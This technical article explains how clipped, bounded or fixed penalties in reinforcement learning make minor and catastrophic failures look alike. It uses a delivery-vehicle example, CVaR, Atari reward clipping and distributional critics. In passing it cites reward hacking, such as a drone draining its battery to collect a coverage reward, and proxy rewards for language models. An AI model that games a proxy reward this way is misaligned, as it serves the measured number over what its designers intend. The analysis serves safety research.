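# Bounded and clipped penalties: how proxy rewards hide the severity of catastrophes

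## Rewards, stand-in rewards and objectives that weight the worst outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, computed by a function that a designer writes. A bounded penalty is a negative reward with a maximum size, so beyond some point, worse outcomes add little or nothing to the penalty. Designers usually create one by clipping every reward to a fixed interval, giving every failure the same penalty, or choosing a smooth penalty function that levels off. Any of these can give a scraped bumper and a fatal crash nearly the same penalty. The problem is most serious for agents meant to guard against rare disasters, because their training objective gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as measured by the reward.

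### Policies and returns

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: given the situation, it picks an action, or a probability for each action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, such as a single delivery trip. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, an episode of $T$ steps has the return

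$$Z=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1},$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Chance plays a part in how episodes unfold, so one policy produces many different returns, and $Z$ is a random variable. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected (that is, average) return.

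### True loss and proxy reward

The true loss of an outcome is how bad it is by the standard the designer cares about. Severity is the size of that loss, regardless of how likely the outcome is. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines risk by both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm. A bounded penalty distorts the magnitude but not the likelihood.

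A severity scale is useful in calculations only if differences on it mean something. Money is the obvious candidate. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) starts from the axiom that a robot's costs are monetary, so the risk of running the robot becomes the deposit its owner would have to put down beforehand. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, already prices crashes for its cost-benefit analyses. In its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), a large-truck crash costs 49,398 dollars on average if nobody is injured, 326,810 dollars if someone is injured, and 15,230,414 dollars if someone dies. The agency adds up costs such as medical bills, lost work and property damage, plus a share of the official value of a statistical life: 0.3% for a minor injury, 59.3% for a critical one, and all of it for a death. Any of these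 weights can be disputed, but by these figures a fatal truck crash is as bad as about 308 crashes in which nobody is hurt.

None of this affects what the agent learns unless somebody writes it into the reward function. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true one. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, a policy optimises the reward as implemented and has no access to what the designer intended. One of its examples is a drone that collects its reward for coverage by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery. The same gap exists for language models, whose developers cannot observe the true objective directly and train on a proxy built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

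### The delivery vehicle

Suppose a self-driving delivery vehicle can stay parked, which earns 0, or attempt a trip, which earns 1 if completed. The trip can end early in a scrape, with a true loss of 10, or a fatal crash, with a true loss of 10,000. The proxy reward matches the true values except that it cannot fall below a floor, written $-C$. Here the floor is −10, so the agent loses 10 in either accident. Each trip is one episode with a single reward at the end, and discounting can be left out.

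These round numbers are invented, but a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is not unreasonable compared with FMCSA's 308, because a scrape is less serious than the average truck crash in police records. The choice of outcomes follows Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021). *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* tests reward functions on a drive that succeeds, a drive that crashes halfway, and a vehicle that never leaves its parking space.

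Staying parked is a natural zero point in the delivery example. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) similarly uses the value of deploying no agent as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. It adds that this line is not enough to define a catastrophe, because a robot that knocks over a vase has done worse than no robot, yet nobody would call that a catastrophe. The definition therefore also measures how far performance falls, compared with the drop from the no-agent value to the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a city-building game whose blocks lie in random order. The scrape in the delivery example is like the knocked-over vase, worse than doing nothing but not catastrophic. With the floor, the reward still shows that both accidents are worse than parking, but not how much worse.

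### VaR and CVaR

In an example of 100,000 trips under one policy, 98,999 succeed, 1,000 end in a scrape and one ends in a fatal crash. Under the true values, the successes add 98,999 to the total return, the scrapes subtract 10,000 and the crash subtracts another 10,000, so the average return is about 0.79 per trip. Parking has a return of 0, so an agent that maximises the average return will drive.

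An objective that averages over outcomes lets many small gains offset a rare disaster, and in some settings people do not accept that trade. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous car that improves its mean travel time by introducing a small probability of collision. Judging each policy by its worst possible outcome, by contrast, is too cautious. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage".

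A tail-weighted objective sits between these extremes. It gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. The standard one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which builds on value at risk (VaR). Both need a risk level $\alpha$, the fraction of worst outcomes under consideration. For returns, where low is bad, Godbout and Durand define them as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : P(Z\le z)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(Z)\,d\beta .$$

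In words, VaR is the return at the edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$, and CVaR is the average return within that fraction.

With $\alpha = 0.02$, the worst 2% of the 100,000 trips are the fatal crash, the 1,000 scrapes and 999 completed trips. Their returns add up to −10,000 − 10,000 + 999 = −19,001, and dividing by 2,000 trips gives a CVaR of about −9.5. An agent that maximises CVaR at this level stays parked. Fewer than 2% of trips end in an accident, so VaR at the same level is 1, the return of a completed trip, and does not reflect the accidents at all.

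(Many papers, Muni and colleagues' among them, write CVaR as the expected return given that the return is no higher than VaR. Godbout and Durand state that this holds for continuous distributions, and with a handful of discrete outcomes it can go badly wrong. Here every trip has a return of 1 or less, so the shorter formula would give back the plain average of 0.79.)

At $\alpha = 1$ CVaR equals the expected return, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a more risk-averse agent. CVaR is also the lowest average return obtainable by multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor between 0 and $1/\alpha$ while keeping the total probability at 1. This form helps in working out what an agent will do, because it shows how much weight each outcome can get. At $\alpha = 0.02$, no outcome can count for more than 50 times its probability.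 Authors who work with losses often use $\alpha$ for the complement, so what they call CVaR at the 98% level is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.02$ here. From here on, CVaR applies to the return of the whole episode, which Muni and colleagues call static risk. Nested risk instead applies the measure afresh at every step. It is easier to compute, but it need not describe the lower tail of the overall return and often makes policies too cautious.

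The reason to go beyond VaR is that it ignores how severe the worst outcomes are. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers for a robot. One has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. At a risk level of 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second, despite its 20% chance of a cost of ten billion. A robot that minimises CVaR picks the first. Banking regulators learned much the same thing from the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) describes how the VaR-based rules ignored losses with less than a 1% probability, which gave banks an incentive to hold positions that were safe in normal conditions but carried large risks in the tail. The committee, which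 sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, calculated as the average of the worst 2.5% of losses.

In practice, CVaR is hard to estimate because few observations inform it. In the delivery example, more than half of the tail's total comes from a single trip out of 100,000, and a sample that missed that trip would put CVaR at about −4.5. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses this by fitting a standard curve for extreme values to all losses above a threshold and extrapolating into the far tail. Neural networks trained this way to hedge financial positions had lower losses in extreme scenarios than networks trained on the raw tail average. Such methods help with scarce data, but they still take the size of each loss from the reward function.

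### Compression: merging and flattening

VaR discards severity in the objective. Compression discards it earlier, in the reward. It is a mapping from true loss to proxy penalty that makes large differences in severity small or zero. To make that exact one needs a unit that both scales share, and the difference between an ordinary success and doing nothing will serve. Let $f(\ell)$ be the proxy penalty for a true loss $\ell$, and suppose $f$ never falls as $\ell$ rises. Let $g$ be the gap between a completed trip and parking in true value, and $g'$ the same gap in proxy reward. For two losses $a<b$, the share of their difference that survives in the proxy is

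$$\kappa(a,b)=\frac{\bigl(f(b)-f(a)\bigr)/g'}{(b-a)/g}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the proxy keeps the difference in full. If it is below 1, the proxy compresses the pair.

When $\kappa = 0$, the proxy merges different losses by giving them the same number, as the delivery vehicle's floor does with the scrape and the fatal crash. When $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1, the proxy flattens the losses, keeping their order but shrinking the gap between them. For example, a proxy that penalized the scrape by 9 and the fatal crash by 10 would shrink a true difference of 9,990 to 1, making $\kappa$ about one ten-thousandth.

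Merging outcomes loses more information, because once two outcomes have the same reward, nothing computed from the rewards, including CVaR, can distinguish them. Performance statistics can have the same defect. Knox and colleagues point out that miles per collision doesn't show how severe the collisions were, while miles per fatality does.

Flattening is easier to miss because a flattened reward can still rank outcomes correctly, which is the most natural thing to check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order of preference. The 9-and-10 proxy preserves that order for individual outcomes: completed trip, parking, scrape, fatal crash. But an agent mostly chooses between gambles, and the proxy can rank those incorrectly. Suppose the choice is between a certain scrape and a 1% chance of a fatal crash, with a safe return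 to the parking space otherwise. In true value the scrape is much better, at −10 against an average of −100. Under the proxy the scrape scores −9 and the gamble averages −0.1, so the agent takes the gamble.

Published reward functions can rank outcomes in the wrong order and penalize crashes too lightly. Knox and colleagues could calculate returns for nine reward functions from research on autonomous driving, one of them written for a racing game. Seven scored a drive that crashes halfway above a vehicle that stays parked. The other two ranked these correctly, but would still score driving above staying parked even if crashes were more frequent than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

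Small numbers alone are no sign of compression. Multiply every reward, good and bad, by the same positive factor, and the factor cancels out of $\kappa$. Expected return, VaR and CVaR all grow or shrink by that factor too, so every policy keeps its rank. Majumdar and Pavone call this property positive homogeneity and describe it as a change in the units of cost. The delivery example shows how different it is from a floor:

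| Outcome | True value | Proxy with a floor of −10 | True value divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trip | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrape | −10 | −10 | −0.01 |
| Fatal crash | −10,000 | −10 | −10 |

A fatal crash has a penalty of 10 in both of the last two columns. Offsetting that penalty takes 10,000 completed trips in the rescaled column but only ten under the floor.

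## Reward clipping

The best-known reward floor in reinforcement learning is −1, and it comes from video games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes an agent that learned seven Atari games with the same network architecture and settings. Scores in these games differ widely in scale, which makes it hard to find one learning rate (the size of each learning step) that suits them all. So during training, every positive reward was set to 1 and every negative reward to −1, while zeros were left unchanged. The agents were evaluated on the games' real scores. According to the paper, clipping could hurt performance because an agent trained this way cannot tell rewards of different sizes apart.

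The 2015 version of the agent, DQN (deep Q-network), made reward clipping standard. DQN uses a neural network to estimate the return that follows each action. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes DQN's rule as clipping all rewards to the interval from −1 to 1. Atari scores change in whole points, so this rule produces the same rewards as the 2013 rule. The practice continues in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reports raw scores.

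### From a sum to a count

Reward clipping replaces a reward $r$ outside the interval with the nearest end of the interval:

$$\mathrm{clip}(r)=\max\bigl(-1,\min(1,r)\bigr).$$

If every non-zero reward has a size of at least 1, each one lands on an end of the interval. For an episode with $N_+$ rewarded events and $N_-$ penalized ones, and no discounting, the return is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathrm{clip}(R_{t+1})=N_+-N_- .$$

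After clipping, the size of an event no longer affects the return. With discounting, an event at step $t$ counts for $\gamma^t$ instead of 1, whatever its size. Clipping thus makes the agent optimise how often rewards arrive rather than their sum, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). This does no harm in Pong, where every reward already lies between −1 and 1. In games with larger losses, clipping turns every loss of 1 or more into −1, so $\kappa=0$ for any two such losses.

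### Large penalties under clipping

The usual examples of clipping involve gains. According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), an agent trained with clipped rewards in Bowling no longer distinguishes between hitting one pin and hitting all ten. A few games also have large penalties, which are closer to the problem of catastrophes.

In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates. The game deducts points for elapsed time at every step. Each missed gate adds five seconds, and *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) explains that the game applies this penalty all at once at the finish. A near-perfect run takes about 500 steps and scores about −3,300, so the game deducts an average of six or seven points per step, which clipping reduces to 1. Clipping also reduces the penalty at the finish to 1, whether the player missed one gate or all of them. The clipped return is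 therefore minus the number of steps, and an agent can ignore the gates without lowering it.

That paper's agent trained on unclipped rewards and averaged −3,697. An average human player scores −4,337, and Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN that trains with clipping, scores −12,958. Removing the clip was not enough by itself, since an ordinary DQN trained on the same unclipped rewards scored −29,751. The successful agent also had a more stable learning rule and a discount factor tuned to about 0.9998, high enough for a penalty at the finish to affect choices made near the start.

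Asterix has an even larger penalty, by accident. Its six-digit score counter resets at a million, which amounts to a reward of −1,000,000 in a single step. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that the ideal policy is to stop collecting points just before the reset. Clipping reduces the penalty to 1, which the next pickup cancels, so an agent trained on clipped rewards has an incentive to keep collecting points.

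### Space Fortress

In Space Fortress, clipping caused a problem that the researchers noticed and had to fix by hand. Psychologists built the game in the 1980s to study how people acquire skills. The player flies a ship around an arena and tries to destroy a fortress that shoots back. The first ten hits must come more than 250 milliseconds apart, or the fortress recovers completely. After that, two shots in quick succession destroy it. A game lasts three minutes, and both the ship and the fortress reappear after being destroyed. The player gains 100 points for destroying the fortress, loses 100 when the ship is destroyed, and loses 2 for each missile fired.

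*Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (Agarwal, Hope and Sycara, 2018) describes training agents on this game. The researchers first added a reward of 10 for each successful hit, because an agent would otherwise earn nothing until it learned the timing. Rewards ranging from −100 to 100 made training unstable, so they clipped rewards to the range −1 to 1. Losing the ship and firing a missile then both gave a reward of −1, so the agent could not distinguish between them by reward. The researchers cut the missile penalty to 0.05, which lies within the clipping range. They also added a bonus of 2 for destroying the fortress, which they applied after clipping.

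| Event | Game score | Clipped | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress destroyed | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Missile fired | −2 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Ship destroyed | −100 | −1 | −1 |

Besides creating the tie between ships and missiles, clipping turns the gain from destroying a fortress into a loss. Destroying one takes at least twelve missiles, ten to wear it down and two to finish it. Doing so with twelve gains 76 game points. With these three rewards clipped and nothing else changed, it loses 11, so the best policy would be never to attack.

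With the repairs, Agarwal and colleagues' agents outscored human players under the original scoring. In the easier version, where the ship turns towards the fortress by itself, the best agent averaged 2,732 points, while human players averaged 1,989 over the last five of their 20 games. In the harder version, the agent averaged 2,403 after first training on the easier one, while the humans averaged 216.

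Still, the repaired rewards do not restore the original proportions. The penalty for losing a ship was 50 times the missile penalty and is now 20 times. It used to equal the reward for destroying a fortress and is now a third of it. This hardly matters for getting a high score in a game. The bigger concern is that the researchers made the repair because the problem was easy to notice. Missiles are part of every game, so a wrong missile penalty spoils learning quickly and visibly. If clipping gives a minor accident the same penalty as a major one that happens once in 100,000 trips, training can go smoothly and nobody has a reason to look for the error.

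### When a count is good enough

Clipping has lasted because in many games the number of rewards an agent collects is a decent guide to its score. *Return-based Scaling* gives this as one reason clipped agents do well overall, although it considers Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve with clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games by comparing a clipped agent with an unclipped one that used Pop-Art, a method that rescales the learning targets without changing the rewards. The unclipped agent did at least as well on 32 games, and its median score relative to humans was 0.4 percentage points higher.

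The totals were similar, but the agents behaved quite differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, far more than a pellet. The clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earns many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to discounting, because with $\gamma=0.99$ both agents optimised only about the next dozen seconds of play. Clipping happened to compensate for this short-sightedness, so the agent trained on the true rewards got a lower true score.

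Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat clipping as a change of objective. They trained three versions of one agent on the Atari games, with eight runs per game: one with clipped rewards, one with Pop-Art and one with raw rewards and no rescaling. The raw version did very poorly. Clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art overall, which suggests that its benefit is not only to keep the numbers manageable. On several games, however, such as Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck in poor policies while the Pop-Art agent scored much higher. Hessel and colleagues conclude that the changed objective is itself useful on many Atari games. They add that clipping may also alter, among other things, exploration and the agent's propensity to take risks, and they leave both to later work.

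The same paper tested two agents on 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. One used the standard Atari shortcuts, including clipping, and the other used adaptive replacements. The adaptive agent did much better, but this is not evidence against the clipped objective, because rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1 and clipping does not change them.

The success of reward clipping on Atari is weak evidence for clipping penalties in a safety setting. In Atari games, an agent that collects many small rewards usually also reaches the large ones, so the number of rewards and the score rise together. The number of accidents may not reflect total harm in the same way, because a policy that causes very few accidents can still cause a fatal one.

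### Clipping each reward or the whole return

The effect of clipping also depends on when the designer applies it. Suppose an episode is now a whole working day for the delivery vehicle, with one reward per trip and no discounting. They could clip each reward and then add them up, as the Atari agents do, or add up the true rewards and clip the total.

| Day | True return | Each reward clipped to [−1, 1] | Whole return clipped to [−1, 1] |
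|---|---|---|---|
| 28 completed trips | 28 | 28 | 1 |
| 30 completed trips, then a fatal crash | −9,970 | 29 | −1 |
| 20 trips, all ending in a scrape | −200 | −20 | −1 |
| One trip, ending in a fatal crash | −10,000 | −1 | −1 |

When the clip applies to each reward, twenty scrapes are penalized twenty times as much as one fatal crash, although in true value the crash is fifty times as bad as all twenty scrapes together. The same reversal occurs for any number of scrapes from 2 to 999. Completed deliveries can also offset the penalty for a crash, so the day with 30 deliveries and a fatal crash scores higher than the day with 28 deliveries and no accident.

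When the clip applies to the whole return, the twenty scrapes and the fatal crash get the same score. This still loses the difference in severity, but it cannot reverse the order of two days, because a higher true return never gets a lower clipped one. It also keeps the deliveries on the second day from masking the crash. However, a day with one delivery scores the same as a day with 28.

### The floor inside the critic

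A critic is the part of an agent that estimates returns, and one common kind, the distributional critic, does something close to clipping the whole return. It estimates the probabilities of different returns rather than just the average return, and an agent needs those probabilities to calculate CVaR. The standard example, C51, comes from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and assigns probabilities to 51 fixed returns, spaced evenly from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$. The paper uses bounds of −10 and 10, chosen after preliminary experiments on five games, so neighbouring values are 0.4 apart.

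After each step the critic updates its estimate. It takes the reward $r$ and each possible return $z_j$ from the next situation, and computes

$$y_j=\min\bigl(V_{\max},\max(V_{\min},\,r+\gamma z_j)\bigr).$$

It then splits the probability of $z_j$ between the two fixed values nearest to $y_j$. For a return of −9.9, three quarters of the probability goes to −10 and a quarter to −9.6, which keeps the average at −9.9. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this projection preserves the average if the returns lie inside the range. A return below the range moves up to the lowest fixed value, which raises the average.

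Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle gives the agent the true rewards, with a full penalty of 10,000 for a fatal crash. At the end of a trip there is no next situation, so $y$ is the reward limited to the range, which is −10 for both the scrape and the fatal crash. Ignoring the small effect of the spacing, CVaR at $\alpha=0.02$ over the 100,000 trips of the earlier example is about −4.5 instead of −9.5, the same as if the fatal crash had never happened.

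In longer episodes, the critic compresses severity further because it limits the return at every step. The crash enters the estimate as −10 at the last step, and discounting shrinks it at each earlier step. At $\gamma=0.99$, the crash counts for about −3.7 a hundred steps earlier, while its true discounted value there is about −3,660.

C51, which otherwise trains like DQN, can cut returns even when the rewards are already clipped. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, returns can reach −100 or 100, but the critic only represents returns from −10 to 10. In Skiing, a clipped penalty of 1 per step puts the return below −10 at any point more than ten steps from the finish, so the critic rates every action there equally bad.

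A lower $V_{\min}$ avoids the clipping but reduces precision. With 51 values from −10,000 to 10, neighbouring values are about 200 apart. Parking, with a certain return of 0, would then appear as a 95% chance of 10 and a 5% chance of about −190. The average would be right, but CVaR at $\alpha=0.02$ would be about −190 instead of 0. More values would help but require a larger output layer. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes C51 as impractical, partly because the range often needs adjusting when the size of the rewards changes.

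Quantile critics avoid the problem because they fix the probabilities and learn the corresponding returns, with no preset minimum. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) introduced an agent with a quantile critic, QR-DQN, and lists the lack of preset bounds as one of QR-DQN's advantages over C51. But if the rewards are clipped, a quantile critic still learns only from the clipped values.

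Fixed ranges are still used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives sample code for C51 that limits every target to the range, and *Plasticine* (2025), a software library for research on deep reinforcement learning, describes C51 with the same fixed set of values. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) uses a critic with a fixed range in an agent meant to avoid variable returns. The limit has no effect if $V_{\min}$ is below every return that can occur. Otherwise, it works against the agent's purpose by making a policy with a rare disaster look steadier than it is, because clipping never moves two values further apart and so can only lower the variance or leave it unchanged.

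### What the risk-averse Atari agents can show

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) applied tail-weighted objectives to Atari games in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, IQN, has a critic that estimates the return at any probability level. To make the agent risk-averse, they had it choose actions by the average of the worst tenth of predicted returns (CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$). IQN recalculates this average at every step from the rewards still to come, so it does not directly optimise the CVaR of the whole episode. They also tried a risk-seeking rule, a rule modelled on human choices, and a milder risk-averse rule that shifts weight towards low returns without ignoring high ones.

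In tests on six games, both risk-averse rules clearly beat the ordinary agent in Asterix and Assault, but the CVaR rule did somewhat worse than it in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking rule did significantly worse in three of the six. Dabney and colleagues say it is an open question why risk aversion helped, and suggest that it may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which brings more points in many games.

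The paper doesn't mention reward clipping, but its appendix takes all remaining settings from QR-DQN. The QR-DQN paper says its training procedure follows the 2015 DQN, which clipped rewards to between −1 and 1. The risk-averse agents therefore almost certainly trained on clipped rewards.

If so, the worst tenth of returns were the futures with the lowest discounted count of rewards. Returns in Space Invaders never fall below 0, as the C51 paper notes, so the worst that can happen is that the rewards stop. An agent that focuses on these futures will try to avoid losing the game early, which fits the explanation about staying alive. The experiments are decent evidence that a tail-weighted objective can change behaviour, and sometimes improve the average score, when the bad outcome is that the game ends early.

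These results don't show how a risk-averse agent handles bad outcomes of different severity, because the clipped rewards contained no such differences. They also don't show that the risk-averse agents did better in their worst games, since Dabney and colleagues reported average scores. Testing either would require a game with penalties of very different sizes, training on unclipped rewards, and raw scores for the worst tenth of episodes.

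## Fixed penalties for failure

A designer can treat different failures alike without clipping, by applying the same penalty whenever an episode ends in failure. In Atari, rewards were compressed as a side effect of stabilizing training, whereas a fixed terminal penalty is usually a safety measure. Researchers have worked out how large the penalty must be for the best policy to avoid failure altogether. That size depends on the other rewards, the discount factor and how long an accident takes to unfold, but not on how bad the accident is.

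### The smallest sufficient penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car heading for a pedestrian. If the car is going too fast, it reaches a state before the collision where braking can no longer prevent it. They call such a state irrecoverable, and assume that failure follows within $H$ steps of entering one, whatever the agent does. The designer lists only the failures themselves, such as the collision. In the analysis, an agent that fails stays in the failed state forever and receives $-C$ at every step.

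To find a large enough $C$, they compare the worst return from staying safe with the best return from failing. An agent that stays safe gets at least $r_{\min}$ per step, which adds up to $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that takes an unsafe action can collect at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the penalties begin, so its return is at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H})-C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

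Failing is never worthwhile if this is less than $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, and rearranging gives

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $H=10$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 per step. That stream of penalties is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure, while a perfect policy could earn a return of 100. The small penalty is enough because it only has to cancel the reward the agent can collect on the way to failure, which is at most about 9.6.

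The formula doesn't account for what the car hits. Collisions with a bollard and a pedestrian require the same $C$ if both become inevitable ten steps ahead. Doubling all the rewards doubles $C$, but increasing $H$, the number of steps between failure becoming inevitable and happening, has a much larger effect. The threshold is about 1.7 per step at $H=100$ and about 151 at $H=500$.

Thomas and colleagues built this rule into a learning algorithm that uses a learned model of its surroundings to look ahead and computes $C$ from the rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots, where failure meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. The algorithm failed far less often than other safe-learning methods without such a model, and its rewards were similar or higher. Setting $C$ higher by hand reduced failures further but slowed learning. A fixed penalty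 therefore works well for its intended purpose, at least when all failures are of one kind.

### Slow failures need larger penalties

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study a penalty that the agent pays once, on failing. They prove that above a finite threshold, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable, and earns as much as any policy that never fails. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because an agent that never fails never pays it. In continuous time, a sufficient threshold is

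$$p^{*}=\bigl(R\,\tau-\underline{V}\bigr)\,e^{T_f/\tau}-R\,\tau .$$

Here $T_f$ is the longest that failure can take once it is inevitable, and $R$ is the highest reward rate available during that time. $\underline{V}$ is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state where failure is still avoidable. The agent's time horizon is $\tau$, and a reward that far in the future counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The threshold grows exponentially with $T_f/\tau$, so the penalty must be very large when failure can take much longer than the agent's time horizon.

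One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near edge, and breaks when it hits the ground. With $\tau=1$ and a shelf that takes 5 time units to cross, a fall lasting 1 unit requires a penalty above 4.4. A fall lasting 5 units requires about 295, and one lasting 10 units about 43,900. In this model the robot falls a fixed distance at a constant speed, so a fall that takes longer ends in a gentler impact. The required penalty therefore rises even though the damage presumably shrinks.

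Another example is a satellite that has to hold its orbit. It fails if it crashes or if it drifts out of radio range, and both failures carry the same penalty. Massiani and colleagues tried several reward functions with the same definition of failure:

| Reward for the satellite | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target point, 0 elsewhere | Any positive amount |
| 1 near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
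| Deductions for high speed and use of the thruster | 136 |

The crash is equally bad in all three rows. The penalty differs because some reward functions give the agent a stronger incentive to fail than others, and the penalty has to outweigh that incentive.

### Failure as an escape from running costs

An agent can also be tempted to fail when failure stops further penalties. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of four states in which every move carries a penalty of 1. The goal is two moves from the start, an unsafe state is one move away, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. If entering the unsafe state carries only the usual penalty of 1, the best policy is to go straight there, because reaching the goal would bring a total penalty of 2. The agent heads for the goal only if the penalty for failure exceeds 2.

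Uncertainty raises the threshold. If the last move to the goal succeeded only one time in ten, reaching it would cost 11 on average, so failure would have to cost more than 11. For the general case, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a sufficient penalty of

$$(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\Delta},$$

or the largest ordinary penalty if that is greater. $D$ is the longest average time that any policy takes to end an episode. $\Delta$ measures how much control the agent has. For each pair of policies, it takes the largest difference between their chances of ending safely from the same state, and then the smallest such difference over all pairs. In the chain without uncertainty, the rewards span 1, $D$ is 2 and $\Delta$ is 1, which gives the threshold of 2. If policies could differ by only one percentage point in their chance of ending safely, the penalty would have to be 100 times as large.

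$D$ and $\Delta$ are hard to measure in a realistic task, so the paper's algorithm estimates the penalty as the gap between the highest and lowest returns the agent predicts. The researchers tested it on a simulated robot that must reach a goal among obstacles, where any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1. A standard learning method and two methods with explicit safety constraints all kept a fairly high collision rate. Replacing the −1 with the estimated penalty cut collisions dramatically, although the robot also earned less reward. The −1 penalty was too small for the task. The estimated penalty reflects how much return is at stake in the task, so it would be the same whether the obstacles were cardboard boxes or people.

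### When every useful policy carries some risk

A penalty that is the same for a scrape and a fatal crash does no harm if the agent can do its job without ever failing, because the best policy never incurs it. The delivery vehicle, however, can avoid all risk only by staying parked. In the earlier example, 1,001 of 100,000 trips ended in an accident. An agent that maximises average return therefore never leaves its parking space if the constant penalty is above about 99, and drives if it is lower.

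Suppose that worn brakes leave the number of accidents unchanged but make ten of them fatal instead of one. The average true return falls from 0.79 to −0.11 per trip, and parking becomes the better choice. Under a constant penalty, the agent's average return stays the same, because it still has 1,001 accidents and receives the same penalty for each. A designer could get the average right by setting the constant to the average true loss per accident, but that loss is about 20 with good brakes and about 110 with worn ones. No single constant is right for both, and the agent cannot learn from its reward that the brakes matter.

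The guarantees behind the sufficient penalties weaken or disappear in such cases. Thomas and colleagues prove their result for deterministic surroundings, where an action always has the same effect. In an appendix they sketch an extension to random effects. They look for a $C$ that makes the agent prefer an action whose eventual risk of failure can be kept below some level $p$ to one whose risk is at least $p$. They assume that the riskier action leads to failure within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of the resulting conditions on $C$ has the denominator

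$$q\gamma^{H}-p,$$

which must be positive. Yet they also note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$. Since $\gamma^H$ is below 1, the denominator is negative for every $p$ above zero, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no constant meets the condition. The difficulty is that the acceptable action can now fail too, so a higher $C$ lowers the value of both actions. A constant may still work in a particular environment, but this argument no longer supplies one, and the paper reports no experiments with random effects.

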